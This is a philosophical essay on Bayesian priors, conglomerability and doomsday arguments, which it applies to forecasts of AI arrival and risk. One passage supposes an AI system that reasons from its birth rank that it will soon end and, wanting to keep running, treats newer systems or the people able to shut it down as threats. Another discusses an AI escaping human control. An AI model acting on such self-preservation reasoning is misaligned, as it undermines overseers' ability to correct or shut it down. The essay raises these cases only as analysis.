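Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, sided with de Finetti and concluded that people who accept fair infinite lotteries must reject conditionalisation as a general rule. In his argument, you know in advance that conditionalising will make you certain of the coin's outcome. If conditionalising were sound here, Reflection would require you to be certain already. But the information behind your 50% credence gives you no reason to be certain, so conditionalising is unsound in this case.

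Clara could respond in the same way. After learning her rank, she would keep her ticket and still value it at 95 cents, which is Gott's answer. She would no longer lose money through the original two trades. The bookmaker could still exploit the difference between her conditional probabilities and her later opinions. For every rank, he would buy a ticket from her for one cent, valid only if she has that rank, and then sell the valid one back to her for 94 cents. This requires infinitely many bets at once, so de Finetti's reply applies to it. The more serious problem is that Clara has given up her rule for combining her prior with her birth rank, so she can no longer use the prior to decide what to conclude from her rank. Anyone who wants a forecast from the two needs some such rule.

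Howson later gave up this solution, calling it "a strategy of despair" in *Beyond finite additivity*, which he submitted in 2019 and which was published posthumously in 2024. He no longer thought Bayesians could do without conditionalisation, which is how they learn from experience, and he now attributed the problem to the lottery.

Howson proposes that if each claim in a countable list has probability 1, then the probability that all of them are true is also 1. He calls this rule C-minus. He argues from logic that if you are certain of some premises, you should be certain of whatever follows from them. The finite axioms of probability guarantee this when there are finitely many premises. Howson finds it arbitrary to stop there, because probability theorists routinely reason about infinite combinations of events.

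C-minus rules out de Finetti's lottery. You would be certain that ticket 1 loses, that ticket 2 loses, and so on, and therefore that all the tickets lose. It also rules out Dubins's example. For each number, you are certain that if it appears, it came from the coin. By C-minus you are certain of all these conditionals together. Since some number must appear, you have to be certain before you look that it came from the coin, so you can't consistently give that a probability of 1/2.

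C-minus excludes Gott's prior as well as the flat one, although Gott's does not lead to a sure loss on the twentyfold bound. On de Finetti's reading, any power-law prior with an infinite sum gives every single total a probability of zero, and C-minus excludes all such priors.

In another respect C-minus is too weak. A variant of Dubins's example, not in Howson's paper, replaces the lottery with a source that gives each number one hundredth of the probability that the coin gives it, and spreads the remaining 99% so thinly that no single number gets any of it. Every combination of a source and a number now has a positive probability, so only the impossible event has probability zero and C-minus is satisfied. But the coin is a hundred times as likely as the other source to produce any given number, so whichever number you see, your probability for the coin will rise from 50% to 100/101, or about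 99%.

So C-minus prevents you from reasoning to a foregone certainty, but you can still reason to a foregone 99%. It is hard to see why only one of these should be irrational. Countable additivity would rule out both, and Howson leaves open whether to adopt it. He does not think the strangeness of violating conglomerability is reason enough to adopt it, since mathematicians have accepted other strange results when they came with useful methods.

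### Where should the rule stop?

Even countably additive probabilities can violate conglomerability if the partition is uncountable. Suppose a point is chosen at random on the Earth's surface, with equal areas equally likely. The probability that it lies within 45 degrees of the equator is 1/√2, or about 71%. Now suppose you learn its exact longitude. If you regard all positions along that line from pole to pole as equally likely, the probability drops to 50% whatever the longitude, because half of each line lies within 45 degrees of the equator. De Finetti cited a paradox of this kind, which goes back to Émile Borel, as a failure of conglomerability.

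Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) uses de Finetti and Dubins's theory of conditional probability, along with some technical assumptions. It proves that if a probability does not add up correctly over infinite families of some size, it violates conglomerability in a partition no larger than that. A uniform probability over a line segment fails to add up in this way, because each point has probability zero and the whole segment has probability 1. To satisfy conglomerability in every partition, you would therefore have to give up the uniform distribution, and the bell curve too.

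The arguments for conglomerability don't seem to stop at countable partitions, and nobody wants to accept what follows if they go further. Opponents of countable additivity conclude that something must be wrong with the arguments. In *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023) argue that the reasons given for countable additivity also support complete additivity, which requires any union of events with probability zero to have probability zero, however many events there are.

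Easwaran's argument about swapping lottery tickets is meant to establish countable additivity without requiring complete additivity, which also covers uncountable partitions. He requires that no rival probability give every member of a partition a higher probability than yours does. No rival can do this in an uncountable partition, because it could not give every member a positive probability. His principle therefore rules out violations of countable additivity and nothing else. But Stewart and Nielsen prove that, in any given partition, the principle is equivalent to the law of total probability and stronger than conglomerability, so it will not persuade someone who already accepts violations of conglomerability. Seidenfeld and his coauthors add that the principle does lead to complete additivity if you apply it to comparisons of likelihood without numbers and count every possible event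 as more likely than an impossible one.

Another reply uses Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability, the standard one in mathematics, in which positions along a line of longitude are not all equally likely. If you learn only that the point lies in a thin slice between two longitudes, the probability that it is within 45 degrees of the equator is 71%, however thin the slice, because the slice is widest at the equator. Kolmogorov's theory gives the same probability conditional on an exact longitude. It defines conditional probabilities for a whole partition at once and requires them to average to the original probability. Countably additive probabilities therefore obey the rule even in uncountable partitions.

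A drawback is that the probability given that the point is on the line depends on which question you were asking when you found out. If you had learned instead that the point lay in a thin strip of constant width along the same line, the probability would be about 50%, and it would approach 50% as the strip narrowed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note that, for any two questions, such conflicts affect only a set of answers with probability zero. With uncountably many questions, however, the conflict can occur with positive probability.

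Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001), in *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*, describe a further anomaly. If you condition on information that settles whether an event happened, the event's probability should be 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, but Kolmogorov's theory doesn't guarantee this. Exceptions almost never occur when countably many yes-or-no questions are enough to generate the information. They can occur when the information is about features of an infinite sequence that stay the same however you change finitely many of its terms.

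Totals and birth ranks are whole numbers, so a doomsday argument doesn't need a rule for uncountable partitions. Howson, in support of C-minus, also gives a good reason to stop at countable ones. We can measure a longitude to only finitely many decimal places, so a measurement puts the point in some interval, and a line can be divided into at most countably many intervals. If conglomerability is a rule about learning from evidence, it only has to cover answers that somebody could receive.

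### Careless limits

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the debate rested on a mistake about infinity, and he complained that the literature had come to teach failures of conglomerability as established truth. He held that we can talk about an infinite set only as the limit of finite sets, and that we must say which limit we mean. On this view, the chance that the second of Lévy's two integers is larger has no definite value unless we specify how the cutoffs on them grow, and the paradox comes from leaving that out.

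Jaynes would tell Clara to name a cutoff M. The bookmaker then loses his guarantee, because Clara's rank will probably be so close to M that she knows the bound holds and keeps her ticket. But her forecast depends on M, and nothing in the flat prior helps her choose it. If M is 10¹⁴¹ and she learns that her rank is 60 billion, she will still sell the ticket for a cent. If M were a million times her rank, she would value the same ticket at 22 cents. Jaynes is right that a careful limit removes the contradiction, but Clara still has no good reason to believe the result.

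### Nobody is ignorant of their rank

So far we have assumed that Clara starts out with no idea when she was born. A critic could object that no such person exists, because anyone who understands the bookmaker's ticket already knows that tens of billions of people came before her. The bookmaker would then never meet a customer who considers every rank from 1 upwards possible, so he would never sell the first ticket.

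The objection protects some forecasters from a sure loss. Suppose Dana uses an exponent of 0.5 and knows that her rank is between 50 billion and 120 billion. Her posterior is an ordinary probability distribution, and only finitely many ranks remain possible, so conglomerability cannot fail over them. But the objection does not help the flat prior, which gives no posterior even when you know your rank exactly.

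The objection overlooks how Dana uses her prior. A doctor may read a test result before she thinks about how common the disease is, but she still has to ask what would have been reasonable to believe without the result. Dana's forecast likewise depends on an opinion about N that leaves her rank out. She never held that opinion, but she uses it to judge how much her rank should count. If no reasonable person could have held it, it does not support her forecast.

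Pruss argues similarly about infinitely many observers. He grants that the paradoxical cases may never come up in physics, but argues that they still show that the probabilities are the wrong measure of what to believe. Those cases alone don't establish this, because a method that fails in cases that never arise can still work well in the ones that do. It is better to ask what Dana would have to believe to repair her prior.

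Dana could cut off her prior at a total of M = 10⁴⁰. The prior then sums to one and satisfies conglomerability, and at a rank of n = 60 billion it still gives the twentyfold bound a probability of 78%. But before taking her rank into account, she must have been 90% confident that N was within a factor of 100 of the cutoff. She must also have given a rank as low as 60 billion a probability of about 2√(n/M), or five in a quadrillion, compared with about 28% under Gott's prior with the same cutoff. Dana can keep her forecast if she is willing to defend those opinions, but they are very specific for someone who claims to know nothing about N.

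The bookmaker can also profit without ignorant customers. Suppose everyone who ever lives uses an exponent of 0.5 and knows their own rank. He buys a ticket on the twentyfold bound from each of them for 84 cents, which they all consider a good price. Whatever N is, more than 95% of the tickets pay a dollar, so people lose more than 11 cents each on average.

A collective loss does not always mean that somebody made a mistake. In the shooting room, a player who knows that the dice are fair should be happy to sell, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if she dies, since her chance of dying is only 1/36. If every player does this, the buyers gain at least 85 cents per player by the time the game ends, even though each player had the odds right. Dana cannot make the same defense if she chose her exponent only because she knew nothing about N. If she had derived her forecast from measured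 rates of growth and disaster, she could cite those rates as the players can cite the dice, and neither her imagined ignorance nor everyone's combined losses would show that she was wrong.

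## Replacing an improper prior with a proper one or a set of priors

The simplest way to repair an improper prior is to impose a cutoff, which restores conglomerability by making the prior sum to one. To see how this affects a forecast, suppose your birth rank is 100 billion, Simpson's round figure, and compare illustrative cutoffs of 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ total births. At about 140 million births a year, humanity would reach the first in roughly 700,000 years. It could reach the second only with a far larger population.

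| Prior | Cutoff on N | Probability of the twentyfold bound at a rank of 100 billion | Chance beforehand of a rank that low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10¹⁴ | 43% | 0.8% |
| Flat | 10²⁴ | 10% | 3 in a trillion |
| 1/N | 10¹⁴ | 95.1% | 82% |
| 1/N | 10²⁴ | 95.0% | 48% |

With the flat prior, the forecast depends heavily on the cutoff. The median total is the geometric mean of your rank and the cutoff, which is about 3 trillion people in the first row and 300 quadrillion in the second. With the 1/N prior, hardly any of the posterior probability lies near the cutoff, so changing the cutoff barely affects the forecast.

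The flat priors still give the twentyfold bound a probability of 95% before you learn your rank, because they make you expect a rank comparable to the cutoff. A rank as low as 100 billion would greatly surprise you.

Brewer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods don't guarantee a good answer for every possible observation. The usual reassurance is that you gave the misleading observations a low probability in advance. But they add that if you think your model gave such an observation too little probability, you should change the model. A flat prior up to 10²⁴ has this problem, because it makes an observer almost certain that more than 100 billion people came before her, and someone who knew nothing about human history would have no reason to be so sure.

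### What could justify a cutoff

Simpson offers a physical argument that N is finite. Thinking uses energy and increases entropy, and in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, a civilisation can reach only a finite supply of usable energy. It therefore cannot produce infinitely many observers.

The 1/N prior already puts all its weight on finite totals, so a reason to believe that N is finite does not make it proper. To make it proper with a cutoff, you need one limit that covers every possible history. You could calculate such a limit by dividing the available energy by the least that an observer needs, if you knew both figures. The limit would rule out larger totals, but you would still have to decide how likely the remaining ones are. If you chose a flat prior up to the limit, you would be 90% confident, before learning your rank, that humanity's total will be at least a tenth of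 that limit.

Simpson also says that civilisations could have an infinite average size only if at least one produced infinitely many observers. This is true of any finite number of civilisations, but infinitely many finite ones can have an infinite average size unless the same energy limit applies to all of them.

Instead of choosing a cutoff, you could require only that the expected N be finite, which SIA needs anyway. But in the model of growth and disasters, the expected N is finite only if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the growth rate. Whether it does is an empirical question, and wanting a well-behaved prior isn't evidence about the answer.

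A better source for a prior is what we know about the risks. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, suggests considering how likely a large asteroid is to hit the Earth, and how likely a species that evolved to be competitive is to destroy itself once it has the technology. If this gives a 50% chance that history ends at 200 billion people and a 50% chance that the total reaches some upper limit, then under SSA a birth rank of 100 billion shifts the odds in favor of the early end to 500 to 1 for a limit of 10¹⁴, and to 5 trillion to 1 for a limit of 10²⁴.

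Raising the limit therefore makes a large future less likely here, whereas it made one more likely under the flat prior. This is because the early end keeps its 50% prior probability however high the limit is, while a flat prior gives small totals less probability as the limit rises. Neal, who rejects SSA, notes that the doomsday effect is already large if the alternative to an early end is only that humanity makes full use of the solar system.

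Brewer and colleagues expect a strong prior to withstand the factor of 1/N, which they call relatively modest. Whether it does depends on how wide a range of totals the prior covers. If you know that N is between one trillion and two trillion, learning your birth rank can at most double the odds between any two totals. In Bostrom's case of 200 billion against 200 trillion, learning it was enough to overturn 99% confidence in the larger total.

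### Simpson's case against the SIA reply

To argue against the claim that SIA cancels the doomsday argument, Simpson makes Gott's prior proper by cutting it off at N = 10¹⁰⁰. SIA then turns it into a flat prior, so you can be 99% confident, merely because you exist, that N is between 10⁹⁸ and 10¹⁰⁰. Simpson calls this pathological and says that the data have little influence on such an informative prior.

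The first complaint seems right, but the second doesn't. Once you learn that your rank is 100 billion, the weights become 1/N again, which spreads your probability evenly over 89 factors of ten. The probability that N lies between 10⁹⁸ and 10¹⁰⁰ drops from 99% to about 2%. The remaining problem is that the cutoff still determines the forecast, giving the twentyfold bound a probability of only 1.5%.

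The objection also applies only to people who combine SIA with the 1/N prior. Olum, whose reply Simpson is criticising, rejects that prior. The cancellation also works when there are two possible totals, each with an ordinary probability.

Probability can pile up in a similar way near an upper limit that is not arbitrary. Brewer and colleagues consider θ, the unknown probability that life arises on a habitable planet, and give it a prior proportional to 1/θ above some tiny minimum. They then apply Neal's method, which takes as evidence only that someone with exactly your memories exists. Such a person is more likely to exist if life is more common, so the likelihood is proportional to θ and the posterior is flat. This implies 99.9% confidence that life arises on more than one habitable planet in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues regard that conclusion as presumptuous, even though the upper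 limit of 1 follows from θ being a probability.

Simpson's own calculation avoids the pile-up by letting both the size and the number of civilisations vary. It depends on his assumption that the total number of observers in the universe is independent of how large civilisations grow. Suppose that either all civilisations reach 200 billion people or all reach 200 trillion. If the universe contains the same number of observers either way, SIA favors neither possibility. But the universe must then contain a thousand times as many civilisations if they are small, and so a thousand times as many people with your birth rank, which restores the whole doomsday shift.

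If the number of civilisations is the same either way, the effects of SIA and your rank cancel as usual, and the shift disappears. Simpson defends his assumption on the grounds that a given total is as likely to come from many small civilisations as from one large one. Assuming the same number of civilisations seems more natural, because how often intelligent life evolves need not depend on how long it survives. So his result doesn't show that SIA generally fails to cancel the shift.

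### Does every proper prior remove the shift?

*The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* claims that the doomsday shift disappears for any prior over N, the number of humans ever born, that sums to one, and survives only under Gott's 1/N prior. If your prior sums to one, there is some number L that N almost certainly doesn't exceed. The paper then supposes that there are L possible humans, of whom N are born. Your chance of being born is N/L, and your chance of having your particular rank, if you are born, is 1/N. The product is 1/L, which is the same for every N.

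A prior that sums to one does guarantee that you can find such an L, but it doesn't follow that there is a pool of L possible people, each with the same chance of being born. This extra assumption is SIA, and it produces the result by itself. We can check this with Bostrom's two totals, taking 1% for 200 billion and 99% for 200 trillion, and setting L to 200 trillion:

200 billion people: 1% × 1/1,000 × 1/(200 billion)

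200 trillion people: 99% × 1 × 1/(200 trillion)

The last two factors have the same product in both lines, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. Under SSA you would replace the chance of being born with 1 in both lines, and the probability of the smaller total would rise to 91%. The prior sums to one in both calculations, so using a proper prior can't explain why the shift disappears in the first.

The supposed immunity of 1/N implies that raising the prior's cutoff moves the forecast away from Gott's, even though it brings the prior closer to his. With a cutoff at 10²⁴, the 1/N prior sums to one, so by the paper's reasoning the shift disappears and the twentyfold bound has a probability of 10%. With a cutoff at 10¹⁰⁰, the probability is 1.5%, and it tends to zero as the cutoff rises further. With no cutoff, the paper gives the bound a probability of 95%.

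### A set of priors

All these repairs still require a single prior, but someone who knows very little about N may doubt that any single prior describes her opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of estimating how likely the Earth is to have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 would find it hard to explain why she didn't say 0.75001.

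The philosopher of science John Norton objects, more fundamentally, that a single probability doesn't distinguish having no idea whether a claim is true from having good reason to doubt it. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, illustrates this with Shakespeare. If you have no idea how many words *The Tempest* contains, a flat prior over 20,000 possible lengths gives each a probability of 1 in 20,000. You might give a similarly low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. Yet you should be astonished to learn that he wrote the screenplay, but not that the play has 16,633 words.

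Norton concluded that ignorance needs a logic without probabilities. Benétreau-Dupin prefers to represent ignorance by a set of probability functions, following the philosopher James Joyce, who compares such a set to a committee. The members disagree, but each updates on new evidence using Bayes's theorem. Your opinion is whatever they all agree on. Norton objects that ignorance means holding none of the possible beliefs, whereas a set seems to represent holding all of them at once. Benétreau-Dupin replies that the set represents one state of mind, and that you don't hold the beliefs of any particular member.

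A set of priors can also avoid a contradiction that Simpson finds in complete neutrality. When he wrote, half the world's countries had fewer people than Slovakia, and half the world's people lived in countries at least as populous as Pakistan. If you forgot where you were born, neutrality about countries would give you a 50% chance of coming from one smaller than Slovakia, and neutrality about people would give you a 50% chance of coming from one at least as large as Pakistan. Together these leave no probability for the countries in between, where 48% of people live. No single probability function can sensibly be neutral in both ways, but the priors in a set can assign different probabilities to both possibilities without any of them being neutral.

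Benétreau-Dupin applies the idea to Gott's argument because he thinks "we shouldn't be able to learn something from nothing." He blames the prior rather than SSA, since you can drop SSA and still get a forecast. If you assume you were probably born about a tenth of the way through history, Gott's prior predicts a total population, N, of about ten times your birth rank. The 1/N prior converts any assumption about your relative position into a forecast of N.

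His set contains every prior proportional to 1/N^k with k above 1, and a forecast counts only if it holds under all of them. He claims that no 95% limit on N can pass this test, and he repeats the claim in his dissertation, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology* (2015). But as we saw earlier, the 95% limits from these priors never exceed 20n, however close k is to 1, so the doomsday conclusion holds under every prior in the set. The expected total, nk/(k − 1), does grow without bound as k approaches 1.

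A larger set of priors would give Benétreau-Dupin the result he wants. He says that we have no reason to exclude any prior that decreases steadily towards zero. The set of all such priors includes ones that are almost flat up to a cutoff and then fall away, for every possible cutoff. At a rank of 100 billion, such a prior gives a 95% limit of about 7 × 10¹³ if its cutoff is 10¹⁴, and about 2 × 10²³ if its cutoff is 10²⁴. No limit is high enough for every prior in the set, so the doomsday forecast no longer follows.

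The larger set also protects Clara from the bookmaker. Before she knows her rank, the twentyfold bound has a probability of at least 95% under every prior in the set, so she still buys his ticket for 94 cents. Once she learns it, the ticket is almost worthless under priors with enormous cutoffs but worth nearly a dollar under steep priors. If she trades only when the trade is favorable under every prior, she will refuse to sell the ticket back for a cent.

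Clara no longer contradicts herself, but she knows in advance that learning her birth rank will replace a confident opinion about the bound with practically none. Before she learns her rank, she gives the bound a probability between 95% and 100%. Afterwards, her probability ranges from almost 0% to almost 100%, whatever her rank is. Philosophers call this widening dilation.

Her choices now depend on how she turns the members' disagreement into a decision. If someone offers her a ticket on the bound for 50 cents, she should refuse it if she goes by the lowest expected value and buy it if she goes by the highest. Benétreau-Dupin lists both rules, along with several others. If she acts only when all the members agree, she has no preference between buying and refusing.

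### Can a set of priors learn?

Suppose astronomers now find evidence of an approaching asteroid that is 1,000 times as likely if the twentyfold bound is true as if it is false. If a member of the set gave the bound a probability of 50%, the evidence raises it to 99.9%. If a member gave it one in a million, the evidence raises it to only 0.1%, and some members started lower still because the larger set contains every possible cutoff. The set's probabilities therefore still range from almost 0% to almost 100%, as they would after any evidence short of proof. The members with very low probabilities prevent the set from supporting the astronomers' forecast, just as they prevent it from supporting Gott's.

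Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. It is especially awkward for people who use sets of priors out of respect for the evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that inertia undermines the view that your set should contain every probability function compatible with your evidence. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia could make your opinion depend on whether you first thought of a hypothesis before or after you got the evidence about it, which Xu finds hard to accept.

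Benétreau-Dupin knows that evidence can't narrow the range of probabilities in the set of all probability functions, a problem called inertia, and he recommends smaller sets that represent something close to ignorance. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of sets. One set that avoids it allows only exponents from 0 to 2 and cutoffs from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴. At a rank of 100 billion, its members assign the twentyfold bound probabilities between 10% and 99.75%. That range is wide enough to block Gott's forecast. After the astronomers' report, every member assigns the bound a probability of at least 99%.

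But the 10% figure comes from the flat prior with the highest cutoff, in the second row of the table. If we allow cutoffs up to 10¹⁰⁰, the lowest probability is 1.5% before the report and 94% after it. Clara can learn from evidence using a set of priors only if the set has a limit on its cutoffs, so she still has to decide how large a total is worth considering.

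## What observer counts imply about AI dates

A prior over N and a birth rank give you a forecast of births. To turn it into a date, you need to know how many people have been born and how many are born each year. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates about 117 billion births up to 2022 and projects another 1.76 billion by 2035. That is about 135 million a year, so the total by late 2026 is roughly 117.6 billion.

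Under SSA, a power-law prior with exponent k gives N a probability of (n/x)^k of exceeding x. The chance that the reference class ends within the next m births is therefore

1 − (n/(n + m))^k

Ten years bring about 1.35 billion births. With Gott's prior, the chance of an end in that time is 1.35/118.95, or 1.1%.

| Prior | End within ten years | End within a century | Median time left |
|---|---|---|---|
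| k = 2 | 2.3% | 20% | 360 years |
| k = 1 (Gott) | 1.1% | 10% | 870 years |
| k = 0.5 | 0.6% | 5% | 2,600 years |
| Flat, cutoff at 10¹⁴ | 0.2% | 1.6% | 25,000 years |
| Flat, no cutoff | 0 | 0 | no limit |

Over short periods the formula is approximately k × m/n, so halving k roughly halves the ten-year figure. SIA lowers k by one, so someone who accepts it needs to start from k = 2 to get the figures in Gott's row.

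The table assumes that births continue at today's rate. If births grew by 1% a year, the median under Gott's prior would fall from 870 years to about 230, though the ten-year figure would hardly change. If births shrank by 1% a year forever, only 13.5 billion more people would be born, yet Gott's prior gives a 90% chance that the number will be higher. A demographer who expected such a decline would have evidence about N that the calculation leaves out.

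The birth rank is uncertain too. Nearly half of PRB's total comes from before the year 1, a period for which population sizes are almost unknown, and PRB thinks its method may undercount. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calls 117 billion far too small. Doubling that total would halve the ten-year figure.

Where you start counting matters much more. By PRB's figures, about 9.7 billion people have been born since 1950. If you take them as your reference class, perhaps because they grew up in a world with computers, Gott's prior gives a 12% chance that births end within ten years and a median of 72 years. That makes the same event about eleven times as likely as in the other calculation. The 1/N prior is neutral about scale only after you have chosen a starting point.

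### Two further premises

Observer counts yield a forecast about AI only if we assume that advanced AI would end the reference class and that nothing else would end it first. Under these assumptions, Gott's prior gives advanced AI a 1.1% chance of arriving within ten years, with a median arrival around the year 2900.

Few people who follow AI would accept such a late date, and they can avoid it by giving up the first premise. Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and also accepts the 1.1%. She must then hold that, if it does arrive in that time, the chance that it ends human births within the same ten years is at most 2.3%. Births might continue under AI, even one that had taken control. They might also stop without a disaster, if people no longer aged and no longer wanted children.

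Without the second premise, the 1.1% covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics and everything else that could end the class, so it is only an upper limit on the chance that AI does so within ten years.

For a flat prior with no cutoff, that limit is zero over any period. Someone who starts from this prior has to be certain, even if she knows nothing about AI, that it won't end humanity in the next ten years or the next million. The conglomerability objection applies here because the priors with exponents below 1, which violate conglomerability, give the lowest risks in the table apart from the flat prior with a cutoff. But the flat prior with a cutoff satisfies conglomerability and puts the ten-year risk at only 0.2%, so the objection removes one bad reason for dismissing the risk but doesn't set a minimum for it.

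### An early catastrophe or a vast future

Comparing just two totals, as Bostrom does, gives a much higher figure. For AI, let the smaller total be 119 billion, which means a catastrophe within about ten years, and let the larger be 100 trillion. Suppose that everything you know about AI makes you only 1% confident of the catastrophe. The larger total is 840 times the smaller, so

prior odds 1 : 99, times 840 : 1, gives posterior odds 840 : 99

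and the catastrophe is now 89% likely. The prior sums to one, so conglomerability is no objection to this argument. Yet Gott's prior, with the same birth rank, gives an end within ten years only 1.1%.

The difference comes from the totals in between. Gott's prior also makes an end within ten years about ten times as likely as a total above 100 trillion, which gets 0.12%. But it leaves almost 99% for everything in the middle, and a comparison of two outcomes leaves that out. Suppose you keep 1% for the catastrophe and divide the rest equally between a total of one trillion and a total of 100 trillion. Multiplying each prior by 1/N, with N in trillions, gives

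catastrophe: 1% × 1/0.119 = 0.084

one trillion: 49.5% × 1 = 0.495

100 trillion: 49.5% × 1/100 = 0.005

The catastrophe now has a probability of 14%. The vast future is still very unlikely, but most of the probability it lost has gone to a future of moderate size.

In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz includes the intermediate totals by using a flat prior that stops at 10¹⁰⁰. Any particular small total is then still more likely than any particular large one, but there are far more large ones. A total of exactly 100 billion is about as likely as a total within 500 of 100 trillion. He notes that this makes you much more confident of being in the first half of humanity than in the second, which may look too optimistic. With his figure of 50 billion past births, the chance of being in the first half is above 99%, and nearly all of that confidence comes from the enormous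 cutoff. The three totals above are safer evidence that leaving out intermediate totals exaggerates the danger, because they don't depend on such a cutoff.

In another of Schwarz's cases, though, there really are only two possibilities. People have built a device that will either kill everyone or secure humanity's survival among the planets for millions of years. It will kill everyone if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even. Given your early birth rank, SSA requires you to be almost certain that the digit is even, although you would naturally give that a probability of 1/2.

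If we replace the device with a superintelligent AI, we get the form of the doomsday argument most relevant to AI risk. The prior is proper, and there is no middle outcome to which the probability could shift instead. To resist the conclusion, you have to reject SSA or explain why it doesn't apply. A reader of Schwarz's post tried the latter, suggesting that doomsday reasoning suits cases where many different processes could each cause extinction with a small probability. That may explain why the argument seems more natural for humanity in general than for the device. But SSA makes no exception for the device, and the calculation is the same. SIA gives the even digit a probability of 1/2, which seems much more reasonable.

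### Whether AI systems count

All the observers so far have been human, but large numbers of conscious AI systems could greatly change the forecast if they belong to the same reference class. Suppose they start to appear in the 2030s at a rate of a trillion a year. Gott's prior gives even odds that the class will end before it gains as many new members as it has had so far, and the AI systems would reach that number in about six weeks. Anyone who accepts this calculation has to think either that conscious AI systems will probably never appear in such numbers or that the class will probably end soon after they do.

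An AI system could also apply the argument to itself, counting only other AI systems. If their number keeps growing exponentially, today's systems are exceptionally early. Under Gott's prior, the forecast depends only on the growth rate, and there is a 50% chance that AI systems end before their cumulative number next doubles. If that number doubles every year, they have a 99.9% chance of ending within ten years, compared with 1.1% for humans by the same method. A system that believed this and wanted to keep running might see newer systems, or the people able to shut it down, as threats.

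A forecast based only on an observer's rank would ignore most of the evidence. Schwarz gives the example of a population of bacteria that has doubled every hour for several days and now stands at 100 million. You would expect it to keep doubling for at least another hour. Someone who looked only at a bacterium's rank would give the population a 50% chance of ending before the next doubling, and would have said the same before every doubling so far. About half of all the bacteria will belong to the last generation, much as most players in the shooting room belong to the last group. But the chance that this generation is the last depends on how much food is left, which can't be inferred from the ranks.

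Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from our being human that superintelligent AI will probably never exist. His reference class is every conscious being in all of space and time. This is a problem because animals greatly outnumber people, so a random conscious being on Earth would almost never be human. Pereira therefore gives larger minds more weight. On his principle, you should reason as if your present experience were drawn at random from all experience, with each moment weighted by how much consciousness it contains.

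He argues that a superintelligent AI would have a far larger mind than ours, and that if people created one, many more would probably follow. These AIs would account for most of the experience that ever occurs. We would then be very unusual in being human, so we should doubt that this will happen.

The argument requires only a proper prior over two possibilities. Suppose you are 99% confident that superintelligent AI is coming, and that it would have a million times as much experience as everything else put together. If it comes, the chance that a random piece of experience is human falls by a factor of a million, so taking into account that yours is human moves your odds from 99 to 1 in favor to about 10,000 to 1 against.

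Pereira considers two ways out. First, the AI systems might spend their computing power on simulations full of minds like ours. He thinks this is unlikely to be enough, since a simulation always has less computing power than the computer that runs it. Second, computers might not be conscious, as the philosopher John Searle argued. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Pereira replies that individual neurons don't understand anything either, yet brains are conscious.

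The weights themselves seem to me a bigger problem. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) gives a deliberately high estimate of 10²⁴ neurons in all the world's insects, and puts a human brain at under 10¹¹. Eight billion people therefore have fewer than 10²¹ neurons in total. If consciousness were proportional to neurons, insects could have a thousand times as much of it as we do, and being human would be surprising with or without AI. Pereira needs a measure that grows much faster with brain size, and he grants that it is an open question whether human minds are large enough to make up for their small numbers.

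To defend counting minds that don't exist yet, Pereira borrows an example from Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people a few centuries later. If you receive an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because nearly everyone who makes that bet will win. This is persuasive, but the plan includes both groups, so you know that the five thousand will exist. With AI, we are trying to find out whether the later group will exist, so a supporter of SIA can agree with Leslie about the emeralds and still reject Pereira's inference.

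Even if we accept the inference, it supports a more modest conclusion about Earth. The reference class covers the whole universe, so our own AI might make little difference to the share of experience that is human-like. Pereira says the argument is about how often civilisations in general create superintelligent AI. It makes ours less likely to do so only because it suggests that few civilisations do.

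### Grace and the empty sky

Katja Grace begins with the observation that we see no signs of other civilisations. We probably would if one had spread widely through our part of the universe, so something must make it extremely unlikely that any given star produces such a civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson called this the Great Filter. It could lie in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins, or in our future, if civilisations like ours hardly ever go on to spread.

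Grace's blog post *SIA says AI is no big threat* applies this argument to an intelligence explosion in which an AI escapes human control and goes on to reshape much of the reachable universe. If that is going to happen here, our star will have passed the entire filter, so nearly all of the filter must be behind us and civilisations at our stage must be extremely rare. SIA favors hypotheses on which many people are in our situation, so it counts heavily against a past filter and therefore against such an explosion.

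Suppose two hypotheses about our region of space are equally likely. On the first, only our planet ever reaches our stage, and its AI then spreads across the region. On the second, a million planets reach our stage and nearly all of them fail soon afterwards. SIA multiplies the weight of the second hypothesis by a million, which leaves the first with a probability of about one in a million. This prior is proper, and the expected number of observers is finite if the region has a limited number of planets, so conglomerability is not a problem here. It could become one if we let the size of the universe vary and gave very large universes too much weight.

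With SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes AI systems, an explosion would make us a tiny minority of it, and Pereira argues that we should strongly expect it not to happen. Grace says we should strongly expect an explosion if the class contains only humans. An explosion that replaced humans would keep their total number small.

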